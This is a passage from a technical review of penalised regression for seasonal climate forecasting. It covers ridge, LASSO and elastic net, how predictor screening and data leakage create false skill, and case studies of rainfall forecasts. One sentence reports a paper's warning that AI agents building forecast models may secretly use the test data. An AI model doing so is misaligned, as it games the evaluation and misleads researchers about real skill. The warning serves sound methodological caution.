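When the noise is strong, it is nearly impossible to identify the five real predictors, and a method that selects predictors will often drop real ones and keep useless ones. Ridge avoids these selection errors because it keeps every predictor and only shrinks the coefficients.

*Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examines theoretically which method has the smallest worst-case error when most true coefficients are zero and the predictors are uncorrelated. Its signal-to-noise ratio is the typical size of a nonzero coefficient divided by the noise, scaled to be roughly the number of standard errors between that coefficient and zero. When the ratio is very low, ridge is optimal. At moderate ratios the elastic net is nearly optimal and ridge no longer is. LASSO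 and best subset selection perform well only when the nonzero coefficients are well above the largest ones that chance produces among the irrelevant predictors. An earlier paper, *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimaxity and higher-order asymptotics* (2022), describes the same shift from selecting predictors to pure shrinkage as the signal weakens.

However, ridge gains little by beating LASSO at low ratios, because setting every coefficient to zero, which is the climatology forecast, is already close to optimal there. If k of the p candidates are real and their ratio is μ, then under the formula of Ghosh and colleagues ridge reduces climatology's error in the coefficients by a fraction of about kμ²/p. With five real predictors out of 60 and a ratio of 0.5, that is 2%. The theory holds in the limit of very large datasets, so the 2% is only a rough guide to a 40-year record. Still, it suggests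 that neither method will beat climatology by much at the ratios where ridge most reliably beats LASSO.

### Whether climate signals are sparse

The case for dense signals comes partly from research on past climates. In 2010 McShane and Wyner used LASSO to reconstruct temperatures from 1,138 natural records, known as proxies, training it on 149 years of measurements. In *Discussion of: A Statistical Analysis of Multiple Temperature Proxies*, Craigmile and Rajaratnam (2011) replied that the proxies could have predictive power collectively even if each contributed very little. LASSO would set many of those small coefficients to zero. It also can't keep more predictors than there are years, and it shrinks the few large coefficients along with the small ones. Craigmile and Rajaratnam thought the elastic net might suit the problem better.

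Hundreds of proxies record the same few temperatures with different errors, which makes them an especially favourable case for this argument. Climatologists built each ocean index to capture one influence. Whether a signal is sparse depends on what the predictors are. The Niño 3.4 box covers 500 cells of a one-degree grid, so an El Niño effect that needs one coefficient in a regression on indices is spread over hundreds in a regression on grid cells. LASSO makes more sense for indices, and ridge or principal components for grid cells.

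Sparsity among indices has some physical support, since forecasters know of only a few strong teleconnections for most regions. Scheuerer and colleagues found that LASSO, trained on the years since 1981, relied on relatively few predictors for East Africa's October–December rains, mainly the dipole and a Pacific index that closely follows El Niño. This is limited evidence for sparsity, because LASSO selects few predictors from a short record whether or not many others matter. When they trained it on 1950–2020 instead, with a different rainfall dataset, it selected more predictors, including the one-month change in Niño 3.4. Many weak signals would produce this result, but the extra predictors did not improve the typical forecast, so the signals were either too weak to use or not real.

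The predictable seasons probably have one or two strong influences, along with others too weak to estimate from 40 years of data. Effects that can't be estimated are of little use in forecasting, so a sparse model is reasonable even if many predictors have real effects.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The discussion so far assumes a well-chosen λ, but the forecaster has to choose it using the same few dozen years. This is usually done by cross-validating about 100 values, from very strong to very weak penalties, on five or ten groups of training years. The forecaster picks the value with the lowest average squared error and refits the model on all the training years.

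Scheuerer and colleagues kept years together in pairs and took each group's pairs from different decades.

Many analysts then apply the one-standard-error rule, which selects the strongest penalty whose cross-validation error is within one standard error of the minimum. *A Double Machine Learning Approach to Estimate the Effects of Musical Practice on Student's Skills* (2018) gives the standard error for ten groups as √(variance of the ten group errors / 10). The rule comes from 1984 work on decision trees by Breiman and colleagues. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) recommends a stronger penalty of this kind when the goal is a simple description rather than the best prediction. In a simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), the rule halved the number of predictors and had the same effect as training on about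 23% of the data.

In seasonal forecasting, the one-standard-error rule can reject a useful model in favour of climatology. If forecast errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the standard error of a mean squared error over 35 years is about √(2/35), or 24% of its value. Suppose the best penalty gives a cross-validated skill of 0.15, so that its mean squared error is 0.85 times that of climatology. One standard error above that is 1.05, so climatology, at 1.00, is within the margin. The rule then selects climatology because it is the simplest model. The same happens whenever the skill is below about 0.19, which would include many useful seasonal forecasts.

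Choosing the penalty with the lowest error has its own problem, because the error curve is usually flat near its minimum, so chance decides where the lowest point falls. In Tibshirani's simulations with three real predictors, LASSO's median error was 2.43 when he chose the penalty by fivefold cross-validation and 1.93 when he used generalised cross-validation, a related formula. That gap is larger than the one between LASSO with fivefold cross-validation and ordinary least squares (2.79). Ridge did worse than least squares in two of his three cases, which a perfect choice of penalty would have prevented, because least squares is ridge with λ₂ = 0.

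The elastic net has two penalties to tune. Zou and Hastie suggest trying λ₂ at 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and cross-validating the LASSO penalty at each value. Since λ₂ = 0 is LASSO, the elastic net would never do worse than LASSO if it were tuned perfectly. In practice it can, because searching several cross-validation curves instead of one gives a poor combination more chances to have the lowest error by luck. Neighbouring penalties give similar forecasts for the same years, so the risk is much less than six times as large. But the possible gain is also small, and 35 squared errors are too few to reliably distinguish a real improvement of 3% from an accidental one. Fixing the ratio of the two penalties in advance leaves only the overall strength to tune, and Scheuerer and colleagues tried this as one of their variants.

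A second tuning parameter can be worth adding. The relaxed LASSO, which has one, performed best overall in the simulations of Hastie and colleagues. It uses LASSO to choose the predictors, then mixes the LASSO coefficients with the least-squares coefficients for the same predictors, so it can undo unnecessary shrinkage. It matched LASSO when the signal was weak and best subset selection when the signal was strong. However, the researchers tuned every method on a fresh validation set as large as the training set, and a forecaster with a 35-year record has no second 35 years to use for tuning. Even with the extra data, all the methods did worse than a forecast of the average at low signal-to-noise ratios when there were 50 cases and 1,000 candidate predictors, because the validation set led to poor choices of penalty.

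When the predictors contain nothing useful, cross-validation should choose a penalty large enough to bring the forecast to, or close to, the average of the training years, which is a safe fallback. LASSO forecasts exactly this average once its threshold reaches the size of the largest correlation between any single predictor and the predictand, because every coefficient is then zero. In the four-index example this happens at 0.45. The ridge forecast approaches the average as λ₂ grows but never quite reaches it.

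Scheuerer and colleagues saw this with East Africa's March–May rains. The fitted coefficients were often zero or very small, and the forecasts were essentially climatology, with skill close to zero. Their model was robust even to adding the interaction columns, which would have ruined a least-squares fit. For the June–September rains, LASSO kept some teleconnections that did not hold in the omitted years, and its skill was slightly, but not significantly, below zero.

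## How predictor screening creates false skill

Scheuerer and colleagues found almost no skill in predicting East Africa's March–May rains, but they could easily have found plenty of false skill if they had picked the predictors once, using the whole record.

In predictor screening, the forecaster usually correlates every candidate with the predictand over all years, keeps the strongest, fits a regression to them and cross-validates that regression. Only the cross-validation leaves any years out. When the forecaster leaves out 1997 and predicts it, the coefficients come from the other years, but the 1997 rainfall was already used to choose the predictors. A candidate that happened to match the very wet 1997 season was more likely to be chosen. Bürger (2019), in *Artificial skill in monsoon onset prediction*, observes that researchers often cross-validate only the fitting step and not the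 whole process of choosing a model.

### A thousand columns of noise

Suppose the record has 35 years and the 1,000 candidates are independent columns of random numbers. A correlation passes the usual 5% significance test if it is above 0.33 or below −0.33, so about 50 columns pass. The best of them typically reaches about 0.55. (The calculation uses the formula t = r√[(n − 2)/(1 − r²)], which Tippett, in *Pitfalls of statistical forecasting*, a set of training slides, gives for converting a correlation into a test statistic.)

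Leave-one-out cross-validation does not reveal that the best column is noise. The column matches the rainfall across the whole record, and removing one of the 35 years hardly changes the fitted line, so the left-out year usually lies near it. The cross-validated skill is about 0.25. In a new year, however, the column is unrelated to the rainfall, so the forecast adds about 0.55² = 0.30 times the rainfall variance to the mean squared error.

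Combining the columns that passed screening makes the false skill much larger. If we flip the signs so that all 50 correlate positively with the rainfall, at about 0.40 on average, and then average the columns, the parts that don't match the rainfall largely cancel. The resulting mean has a correlation of about 0.95 with the rainfall.

| Regression on noise | Apparent skill, cross-validated after screening | True skill in new years |
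|---|---|---|
| Best single column | 0.25 | −0.29 |
| Mean of the 50 columns that passed | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The 50 columns rise and fall together in the training years only because the forecaster chose them all to match the same rainfall. In new years they no longer do, so their mean stays close to zero and the forecasts stay close to average rainfall.

Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation*, a statistics teaching example, uses 1,000 random "genes" to predict a coin flip for each of 200 people. Picking the 20 most significant genes from all the data and then cross-validating gives an estimated error rate of 3%, although no method can do better than about 50%. Repeating the selection inside each fold gives an estimate close to 50%.

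Tippett's example is closer to forecasting practice. A forecaster starts with 40 runs of a climate model and keeps those with skill above a threshold. The forecaster then compresses these runs into principal components and keeps the components that also show skill. The cross-validated forecasts had a correlation of 0.84 with the observations. When Tippett applied the same steps to random numbers 1,000 times, the average correlation was 0.8.

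### When the candidates are points on a map

Neighbouring points on an ocean or pressure map have similar values, so a map with 1,000 points holds far fewer than 1,000 independent candidate predictors. DelSole's 2010 lecture *Pitfalls of Statistical Prediction* estimated the effective number for several fields in April. It is about 28 for the height of the 500-hPa surface, which varies smoothly over large distances, and 208 for east–west winds near the surface. Seven such fields together have about 505.

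This lowers the highest correlation expected by chance, but not by much. With 35 years of data, the highest correlation is typically 0.38 among 28 independent candidates, 0.48 among 208 and 0.52 among 505. Adding more months and fields soon brings the total back to 1,000.

On average, about 50 in 1,000 points still pass the 5% test by chance, but they now come in patches. If the map has 28 independent regions, roughly a quarter of noise maps will show nothing significant, and the rest will show one or more patches of about 36 points each. Such a patch looks like a teleconnection, and forecasters commonly draw a box around it and use the average inside as a predictor, which keeps the accidental correlation.

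To test how convincing such patterns can be, DelSole matched Indian monsoon rainfall with randomly selected ocean temperature maps. In three trials, the resulting correlation patterns explained 28% to 32% of the rainfall variance, compared with 39% for the pattern from the real maps.

He also built two predictors from real correlation maps, one for January–March ocean temperatures and one for April–June. Together they explained 74% of the variance of monsoon rainfall over 1950–1989. The maps used no data from 1990–2006, and the forecasts for those years had a correlation of −0.12 with the rainfall.

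### The monsoon forecasts again

The lecture draws on DelSole and Shukla (2009), *Artificial Skill due to Predictor Screening*, which examined whether the bias from predictor screening could explain the apparent skill of published forecasting models. One of their cases was the India Meteorological Department's system, which used five or six predictors. They generated 200 random series, chose the six that correlated best with monsoon rainfall over 1981–2004, and cross-validated two regressions, one on those six series and one on the department's predictors. After they accounted for screening, the skill of the department's model was consistent with no skill.

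That does not prove that the department's predictors were noise. In a table that DelSole reproduces, the six predictors' correlations with rainfall over 1958–2000 range in size from 0.36 to 0.55. Over 43 years, the best of 200 random series would typically reach about 0.44. Producing a correlation of 0.55 by chance would take roughly 5,000 independent candidates. A search through several fields, each for several months, could come close to that number, so whether chance could explain the correlations depends on how many candidates the department examined.

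Bürger found a milder case in the department's forecasts of when the monsoon reaches Kerala. The forecasters had screened correlation maps for 1975–2000 and then tested the model on 1997–2007, so they had used four of the 11 test years to choose the predictors. Bürger thinks this overlap probably inflated the reported correlation of 0.78, but was small enough that the figure is still roughly right.

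*Long Lead Statistical Forecasts of the Indian Summer Monsoon Rainfall*, which used an algorithm to search for causes of monsoon rainfall, also shows a gap between hindcasts and realistic forecasts. Its hindcasts had a correlation of about 0.8 with the observations, but forecasts made as they would have been in operation had a correlation of about 0.4 over 1981–2004. Screening could produce such a drop, though it isn't the only possible cause.

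### The long rains of the Horn of Africa

The clearest test in seasonal forecasting comes from Deman, Koppa and colleagues (2022), in *Seasonal prediction of Horn of Africa long rains using machine learning*. They ran the same models on the same data twice and changed only how they screened the predictors.

The researchers predicted rainfall totals for March, April and May over the drylands of Somalia, northern Kenya and part of eastern Ethiopia, one to three months ahead, using a 34-year record (1981–2014). They chose some predictors by physical reasoning, tracing where the moisture in the region's rain had evaporated and averaging ocean temperature, soil moisture, land temperature and vegetation over those source areas. They added climate indices that correlated significantly with the rainfall, and clusters of map points where ocean temperature or east–west wind correlated significantly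 with it.

The researchers compared ridge regression, LASSO, a random forest and a neural network with one hidden layer. They used nested cross-validation with five outer folds for testing and four inner folds for tuning, though the network had a single validation set instead of the inner folds. In one version, they calculated the screening correlations from all 34 years. In the other, they recalculated the correlations for each outer fold, leaving out that fold's test years. The benchmark was SEAS5, the European dynamical model.

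Their measure was the Kling–Gupta efficiency:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²]

Here r is the correlation, α is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the observations, and β is the forecast mean divided by the observed mean. A perfect forecast scores 1. Climatology has r = 0, α = 0 and β = 1, so it scores 1 − √2 = −0.41. Deman and colleagues treat any higher score as showing some skill.

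That threshold is easy to exceed. Random forecasts with the right mean and the right amount of variation score 0, well above climatology, although their mean square error is twice that of climatology. High scores are more informative, because the score can never exceed the correlation.

When predictors were screened on all years, the best scores one month ahead were 0.27 for March (LASSO), 0.30 for April (ridge) and 0.60 for May (ridge). These models often beat SEAS5, and LASSO and ridge beat it consistently two and three months ahead. The correlations were similar to those in earlier studies of East Africa that screened predictors the same way.

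When predictors were screened inside the folds, the correlations rarely exceeded 0.2 and some were negative. All four models generally scored lower than SEAS5, which is a weak benchmark for this season. The hindcasts also stayed close to the average and missed nearly all the extremes. Forecasts built on accidental correlations would do the same, because the predictors no longer give consistent signals in new years, though penalties also pull forecasts towards the average.

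Ridge and LASSO looked best under the flawed procedure. A likely reason is that the screening selected predictors for their linear correlation with rainfall, which linear models exploit. With correct screening, the random forest did best of the four at one month, LASSO at two and the network at three. This order probably means little, because each test fold had only six or seven years. With no real skill, an average of five correlations from such small samples would vary by about ±0.18.

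A study that screens predictors on all years can report that LASSO beats a random forest when neither has any skill. The result is also weak evidence against machine learning in general. Deman and colleagues point out that 34 years is very short for a neural network and that linear screening may have discarded predictors with a nonlinear effect.

Screening predictors without the test years slightly underestimated skill, because it used about 27 years of data and a real forecaster would have had all 34. That difference can't explain most of the drop in skill. When the researchers recalculated the correlation maps for slightly different periods, the clusters changed, as one would expect if the patterns were accidental.

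### Other ways for test years to leak

A shared trend can look like a teleconnection. If a steady trend accounts for half the variance of an ocean index and half the variance of a region's temperature, the two will have a correlation of about 0.5 even if they are otherwise unrelated. Cross-validation won't reveal this, because the left-out years follow the trend too. The forecasts may be good while the trend lasts, but a regression on the calendar year would do as well. Scoring the forecasts against a climatology baseline that includes the trend avoids crediting the index with skill that comes from the trend.

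Removing the trend can itself leak information from the test period into training. Furtado, Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Taking the Garbage Out of Data-Driven Prediction Across Climate Timescales*, trained a small neural network to predict monthly temperatures in the American Southwest four months ahead, with test data from 2002–2024. The warming trend was 0.03 °C per decade in the training years (1900–1979) and 0.10 °C per decade over the whole period. Using the whole-period trend lowered the test error because it gave the model information about warming that had not yet happened. This had the largest effect of the three mistakes they tried. The other two, taking the climatology from 1991–2020 and leaving no gap between the training and test periods, also made the model look better than it was.

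Gaps matter because neighbouring rows may be near-copies. December–February and January–March share two months, so if a dataset has a row for each, leaving one out still leaves most of its weather in the training set. The problem is larger with daily data. *CNN-based forecasting of early winter NAO using sea surface temperature* (2026), a neural-network study of a pressure pattern over the North Atlantic, had 5,124 training samples from only 84 winters. It left out whole years, which avoids the worst of the overlap, but it also used the left-out year to decide when to stop training, so it describes its results as not a fully unbiased estimate of skill.

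Leaks of this kind can favour complex models. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effects of many leaks on 2,047 classification datasets. Copies of test rows in the training set inflated the scores of random forests more than those of logistic regression, because a flexible model can memorise individual rows.

Standardising the predictors on all years is a much smaller problem. Roth found that it changed the AUC, a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, by no more than 0.005. Choosing among models by their test results raised the AUC by 0.040. Selecting features on all the data made almost no difference in typical datasets, but added 0.018 where there was more than one feature for every ten rows. Half of Roth's datasets had more than about 1,900 rows and none had fewer than 100, so the selection effects should be larger in a short climate record.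 *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised pre-processing* (2019) shows that keeping the columns with the highest variance across all the data can considerably bias the estimated error, even though this step ignores the predictand.

Trying many models on the same test years creates false skill, just as screening many predictors does. Tippett simulated 30-year forecasts with no skill. One such forecast has a 5% chance of a correlation above 0.3, but the best of ten has a 42% chance. Forecasters try many models whenever they adjust the number of EOFs or the edges of an ocean region until the cross-validated score stops improving. Researchers have tried far more by searching exhaustively through predictor combinations for South Korea. In *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026) write that the choice of thresholds and forecast regions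 can also inflate skill. They also warn that a researcher who lets AI agents build the model needs a way to confirm that the agents did not use the test data.

The choice of test period can also inflate apparent skill. Bürger examined a method that predicts when the monsoon will reach India's Eastern Ghats from temperatures at two "tipping elements". Its developers reported a correlation of 0.62 for 2005–2015, but Bürger found only 0.24 over the longer record. By the developers' count, 73% of the forecasts were within a week of the actual date, compared with 75% for always forecasting the average date.

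### Why a penalty does not cure it

Penalised regression protects against noise only if the cross-validation that sets the penalty can detect that noise. Cross-validation usually can if LASSO is given all 1,000 random columns, because the columns it selects using the training years tend to predict poorly in the left-out years.

Suppose a screening on all years keeps 50 of 1,000 columns, and LASSO receives only those 50, with no record of the other 950. Because the screening included the years that cross-validation later leaves out, the 50 columns match the rainfall in those years too. Weak penalties then give the lowest cross-validation error, so cross-validation selects a weak penalty.

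Using LASSO without prior screening is safer, but it can still keep irrelevant predictors. In a simulation in *Marginal false discovery rates for penalized regression models* (2016), with 100 cases and 600 candidates, penalised regression tuned by cross-validation kept more than 30 pure-noise predictors on average. Such predictors make the forecasts worse, but the loss of skill will be visible in a fair test.

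The lowest error found while tuning tends to underestimate the true error, because it is the best of many tries. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features and two classes that did not differ. They tuned a classifier that, much like LASSO, shrinks features until many drop out. Its lowest cross-validated error was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets, although the true error was 50%. The same happened in 38% of the datasets with a support vector machine, a more flexible classifier with two settings to tune. Putting the whole tuning procedure inside an outer cross-validation loop removed nearly all of the bias.

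### Remedies and their costs

Nested cross-validation is the standard remedy, provided that both screening and tuning are done inside the loop. However, it leaves a smaller sample for every decision. In a five-fold test on 34 years, each screening uses about 27 years and each inner model about 20. A predictor with a true correlation of 0.4 has about a 67% chance of passing the 5% test with 35 years of data but only 54% with 27, so screening inside the loop also misses more of the real signals. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), a paper on software for nested cross-validation, cites evidence that nested cross-validation removes the inflation but makes the estimates more variable in small samples. Since each fold may choose different predictors, the result measures the skill of the procedure, not of any one list of predictors.

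Gaps between training and test years leave even fewer years for training. *LatENSO v1.0* (2026), an El Niño forecasting system, tests on four blocks of about 11 years each and discards roughly two years on each side of a block, which leaves 29 to 31 years of a roughly 43-year record for training. It recalculates climatologies, coefficients and scaling in every fold, but the paper acknowledges that the neural network that compresses the ocean maps was trained on the full record.

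Cross-validated correlations can also be too low. Leaving out a wet year makes the average of the remaining years slightly drier, so leave-one-out climatology forecasts have a correlation of exactly −1 with the outcomes. *A Degeneracy in Cross-Validated Skill in Regression-Based Forecasts* (1993) found that this bias becomes severe when the predictors are weak, as they often are in climate prediction. A strongly negative leave-one-out correlation may therefore mean only that the model has no skill. Larger folds reduce the bias but leave less data for training. For Texas, leave-one-out and tenfold tests gave conflicting results.

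A forecaster can instead set aside some years until the model is final. Tippett (2010), in *Predictor selection*, explains that years used to choose between models cannot also be used to measure the chosen model's skill, so the forecaster needs a third set of data besides the training and selection years. But with ten years set aside, correlations for forecasts with no skill would still vary by about ±0.33.

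A stricter significance test needs no extra years of data. To keep the chance of even one false predictor among 1,000 candidates at 5%, the correlation over 35 years has to exceed 0.63 in magnitude. That threshold would exclude the noise, but also Niño 3.4 as a predictor of rainfall at Lusaka, where the correlation is −0.49.

DelSole advises limiting the candidate predictors beforehand on physical grounds, which uses none of the record. He suggests allowing about one predictor for every ten independent cases, or three or four for a 35-year record. Restricting candidates to those with a known physical basis can miss a real influence that nobody has thought of. Tippett considers a physical explanation good to have but not enough, and people can easily think of one after seeing the correlation.

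The cleanest test of a model's skill is to forecast seasons that haven't happened yet. Aitken and colleagues recommend fixing the target in advance and registering each forecast publicly before the season. This gives a seasonal forecaster one new test case a year.

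## Elastic net and other penalties against LASSO

A fair comparison of penalties changes only the penalty and keeps the predictors, training years and test years the same. Researchers have rarely done this for seasonal forecasts. Where they have, the elastic net predicted about as well as LASSO. The more impressive results for more complex penalties come from studies that also gave the model extra information, or that compared the model with something other than ordinary LASSO.

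### East African rainfall

Scheuerer and colleagues designed their system for the climate outlook forums that issue seasonal forecasts for 11 East African countries. It gives the probabilities of below-normal, normal and above-normal rainfall for each cell of a half-degree grid. It uses observations up to the end of January to forecast the March–May rains, up to the end of April for June–September and up to the end of July for October–December.

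For each omitted year, the researchers first dropped any index that did not correlate significantly with at least one rainfall EOF. The significance level was 10% times the square root of the EOF's share of the variance, so the test was stricter for minor EOFs. With seven EOFs, a useless index still has up to about a 24% chance of passing at least one test, so selection depended heavily on the penalty. They then used the penalised regression to forecast the strength of each EOF and converted these forecasts into probabilities, allowing for the size of the errors in the training years.

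They tried LASSO and two elastic nets, one with a fixed ratio between its two penalties and one that also tuned the ratio. They calculated Brier skill scores for 1993–2020 and resampled the 28 years 1,000 times to see how much each score depended on particular years. They treated skill as significant if the 5th–95th percentile range of the resampled scores excluded zero.

For October–December, LASSO and both versions of the elastic net had positive skill, with very similar scores. For March–May and June–September, none of them differed significantly from climatology. There was so little to predict in those two seasons that they provide little evidence for comparing the penalties.

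The candidates gave the elastic net a reasonable chance to do better. They included Niño 3, Niño 3.4 and Niño 4, which measure overlapping parts of the same ocean, and two temperature gradients calculated from Niño 4. But the choice among near-copies affects the coefficients much more than the forecasts, so the elastic net had little to gain by sharing the weight. (The resampling shows the uncertainty in each model's score, not in the difference between two models, so it could have missed a small advantage for either penalty.)

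Scheuerer and colleagues also found little difference when they replaced the indices with EOFs of ocean temperature, which are derived from the data. LASSO did about as well for October–December. For June–September it did slightly better, but still not significantly better than climatology.

The dynamical model SEAS5 clearly gave the best forecasts for October–December. LASSO's forecasts were often in the same direction but weaker. In 2019, for example, LASSO correctly favoured a wet season, but only slightly, because the Pacific gradient was close to neutral and a wind index indicated the opposite. SEAS5 forecast the wet season with much more confidence.

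Confident forecasts hurt SEAS5's score in the other two seasons. Its March–May signals did not match the rainfall, and its June–September score was significantly below zero. No forecast significantly beat climatology in either season. Adding the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical rain that moves eastward around the globe over several weeks, did not produce significant skill, and neither did forecasting March, April and May separately.

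### Interactions and a longer record

The same study tested whether a linear model benefits from more features. The 14 candidates were 11 indices of ocean temperature and equatorial wind, the latest monthly changes in Niño 3.4 and the dipole, and a further wind index. The 392 possible interaction columns (14 × 14 × 2) include 28 that pair an index with itself, which lets its effect differ between high and low values.

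Screening reduces this number considerably. If six indices pass, they still produce 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 interaction columns, nearly twice the 39 training years.

For October–December, adding the interactions made the forecasts worse. Scheuerer and colleagues think the extra columns required a stronger penalty, which also weakened the real signal. A rough calculation supports this. The largest chance correlation with rainfall over 39 years is typically about 0.32 among 14 unrelated columns and about 0.48 among 400. Interaction columns overlap, so the real increase would be smaller, but excluding the noise still requires a higher LASSO threshold, which also shrinks the dipole's coefficient more.

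In the other two seasons the interactions made no significant difference, although the June–September score was slightly higher with them.

The design may have missed some useful interactions. The researchers screened the indices before building the interaction columns, so they would usually have discarded an index that has no overall correlation with rainfall and matters only in combination with another. Keeping all 14 would have avoided this but added several hundred columns.

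A longer record should help the larger model most. To test this, they trained both versions on gauge data for 1950–2020 and, as a control, on the same gauge data for 1981–2020. They needed the control because their main results came from a different dataset, CHIRPS. The additional 31 years only brought the interaction model's October–December forecasts up to about the level of plain LASSO. The best score came from the shorter CHIRPS record. That score is not strictly comparable, since they tested each model against the dataset it was trained on, but it gives no reason to prefer the longer record.

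For March–May, the longer record made the scores slightly worse. Changing teleconnections could explain this, but so could chance.

### Spring rain in South Korea

Lee, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Spring precipitation forecasting with exhaustive searching and LASSO using climate teleconnection*, also found no advantage for the elastic net. They predicted spring rainfall in South Korea, taken as the median of 93 weather stations. Each candidate predictor was the difference in winter sea level pressure between two points on the globe. They searched the pairs exhaustively and kept 37 with correlations above 0.55. These fell into three groups, located in the Arctic Ocean, in the South Pacific and around South Africa.

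The 37 predictors overlapped heavily, and LASSO kept five of them. Its forecasts had an R² of 0.72 against the observed rainfall. The elastic net and multiple regression were not significantly better.

An R² of 0.72 would be extraordinarily high for a seasonal rainfall forecast. It measures forecasting skill only if the researchers repeated the search with the test years left out. Their conference summary, *Exhaustive Searching and LASSO for Reliable Drought Forecasting over South Korea* (Lee, Kong and colleagues, 2023), presents the search as a step before the LASSO fit and mentions no held-out years. The abstract of the full paper describes the same order.

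If the search used every year, five predictors with no real connection to the rainfall could produce nearly the same R². Suppose each has a correlation of 0.55 with the rainfall because the search selected it for that, and they are otherwise unrelated. They then have correlations of 0.55² = 0.30 with one another, and their average explains

5 × 0.55² / (1 + 4 × 0.55²) = 0.68

of the rainfall variance in the years searched. With correlations of 0.58, the figure is 0.72.

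The search was probably large enough to find such predictors. A map with only 1,000 points has 499,500 pairs. Many of these pairs are nearly identical, but with 35 years of data, about 1,600 independent candidates are enough to expect one correlation beyond ±0.55 by chance.

The R² can't show whether the pressure patterns reflect a real teleconnection or a chance match found by searching. The comparison of penalties has the same weakness, because every model started with predictors that already matched the rainfall. Scheuerer and colleagues cite the Korean result as agreeing with theirs, but their own comparison is much stronger evidence because they repeated the selection for every omitted year.

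A follow-up paper, *The more the better or the less the better* (Lee, Kong and Singh, 2025), added ocean temperatures to the pressure differences and again used correlation thresholds to choose the final predictors.

### Penalties for ocean maps

More complex penalties are more useful when the predictors are cells on a map, because LASSO tends to pick isolated cells from a broad pattern. Stevens, Willett and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Graph-Guided Regularized Regression of Pacific Ocean Climate Variables to Increase Predictive Skill*. They predicted November–March precipitation in the southwestern United States from monthly Pacific temperatures for July to October. Averaging the temperatures over 10-degree boxes left about 900 predictors. They trained on the 50 winters from 1940/41 to 1989/90 and tested on the next 29.

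Their method, graph total variation, adds a second charge to the LASSO penalty:

λ₁ Σⱼ |βⱼ| + λ_TV Σⱼₖ √|cⱼₖ| × |βⱼ − sⱼₖβₖ|

Here cⱼₖ is the correlation between boxes j and k, and sⱼₖ is its sign. If two boxes have a correlation of 0.81, the weight on the gap between their coefficients is √0.81 = 0.9. Coefficients of 0.30 and 0 therefore add 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 to the sum, while two coefficients of 0.15 add nothing. For negatively correlated boxes, such as those at opposite ends of the tropical Pacific during El Niño, the penalty favours coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. The researchers ignored correlations weaker than 0.5, a threshold they chose by cross-validation.

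The method needs good estimates of roughly 400,000 correlations, and 50 winters provide only rough ones. Stevens and colleagues therefore also estimated them from 40 runs of a climate model covering 1940–2005, about 2,600 simulated years. They still fitted the regression to observed temperatures and precipitation.

They compared two versions of the new penalty with LASSO, with ordinary regressions on one or two indices, and with fused LASSO, which pulls the coefficients of boxes neighbouring in space or time towards each other. The table gives the mean squared error for the region's average precipitation in the test winters. Since they scaled the precipitation to a variance of 1, always forecasting the mean would score about 1.

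| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Regression on Niño 3.4 | 0.98 |
| Regression on Niño 3.4 and a New Zealand index | 0.87 |
| LASSO | 1.01 |
| Fused LASSO | 0.98 |
| Graph penalty, observed correlations | 1.01 |
| Graph penalty, simulated correlations | 0.67 |

With simulated correlations, the graph penalty did far better than LASSO and had the lowest error in 15 of the region's 18 climate divisions. It did no better than LASSO when the correlations came from the observed record. The gain therefore came from using the penalty to add information from the simulations, not from the form of the penalty alone.

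(The researchers also report that their best model explained 42% of the variance. An error of 0.67 implies an improvement on climatology of only about a third. The likeliest reason for the difference is that their R² is a squared correlation.)

Because Pacific teleconnections seem to have changed since the 1970s, the researchers gave each of the 50 training winters 0.9 times the weight of the following one in every model. Averaging with these weights reduces noise only as much as averaging about 19 equally weighted winters. This made it harder for LASSO to select among 900 boxes, and it did slightly worse than a regression on Niño 3.4 alone.

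The regression on two indices beat every penalised model that used only observations, but its design benefited from some hindsight. Earlier work had singled out the New Zealand index because it correlated highly with the region's precipitation over the last four decades, a period that includes most or all of the test winters. The decision to emphasise recent winters also drew on studies from long after 1990.

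The test years were otherwise independent, since cross-validation within the 50 training winters set the penalties and the correlation threshold. Stevens and colleagues also resampled the 40 climate model runs 1,000 times, and the R² always stayed above 0.30, so the result does not depend on a few simulations. This resampling does not measure how much the result would change with a different set of 29 winters.

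In *Investigating Predictability of the TRHR Seasonal Precipitation at Long Lead Times*, Peng, Li and Albertson (2021) used an elastic net to forecast May–September rainfall in the Three-Rivers headwaters, the part of the Tibetan Plateau where the Yellow, Yangtze and Mekong rivers begin. They did not compare it with LASSO. Their predictors were temperatures in the Pacific and Indian Oceans. They reduced these to 1,343 by max pooling, which meant dividing the map into blocks of four by four one-degree cells and keeping the highest value in each. They did this because a warm patch may shift by a few degrees from year to year without losing its effect on rainfall.

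They set the ratio of the elastic net's penalties very close to ridge, partly because this makes the map of coefficients easier to read. They trained on 1981–2000, tested on 2001–2019 and tried every lead from 0 to 24 months. The elastic net had statistically significant skill at leads of 13–14 and 21–24 months. Pooling helped, especially at 13 months, where the skill was not significant without it.

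The comparison methods were ordinary least squares, a regression on 50 EOFs and canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combination of predictors that correlates best with the predictand. With 20 training years, all three could overfit badly. Outperforming them is good evidence for regularisation, but LASSO on the same pooled temperatures might have done as well.

The skill is also uncertain. Peng and colleagues tested 25 leads at the 10% level, so a couple could pass by chance. Six passed, but neighbouring leads use similar ocean maps, so these amount to roughly two separate results. They found no significant skill at leads of a year or less, and suggest that at these leads the signal may have moved from the ocean into parts of the climate system they did not include.

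The test years were also not fully independent. Both the rainfall and the ocean temperatures shifted around 2000, and the researchers removed the shift by standardising the two periods separately. This used the average and variability of the later 19 years, which a forecaster in 2001 could not have known.

*Bound on forecasting skill* (2024) examines how well anyone can predict the yearly number of Atlantic tropical cyclones, including hurricanes. In that study, an elastic net using ocean maps did about as well as a model based on selected climate features.

 

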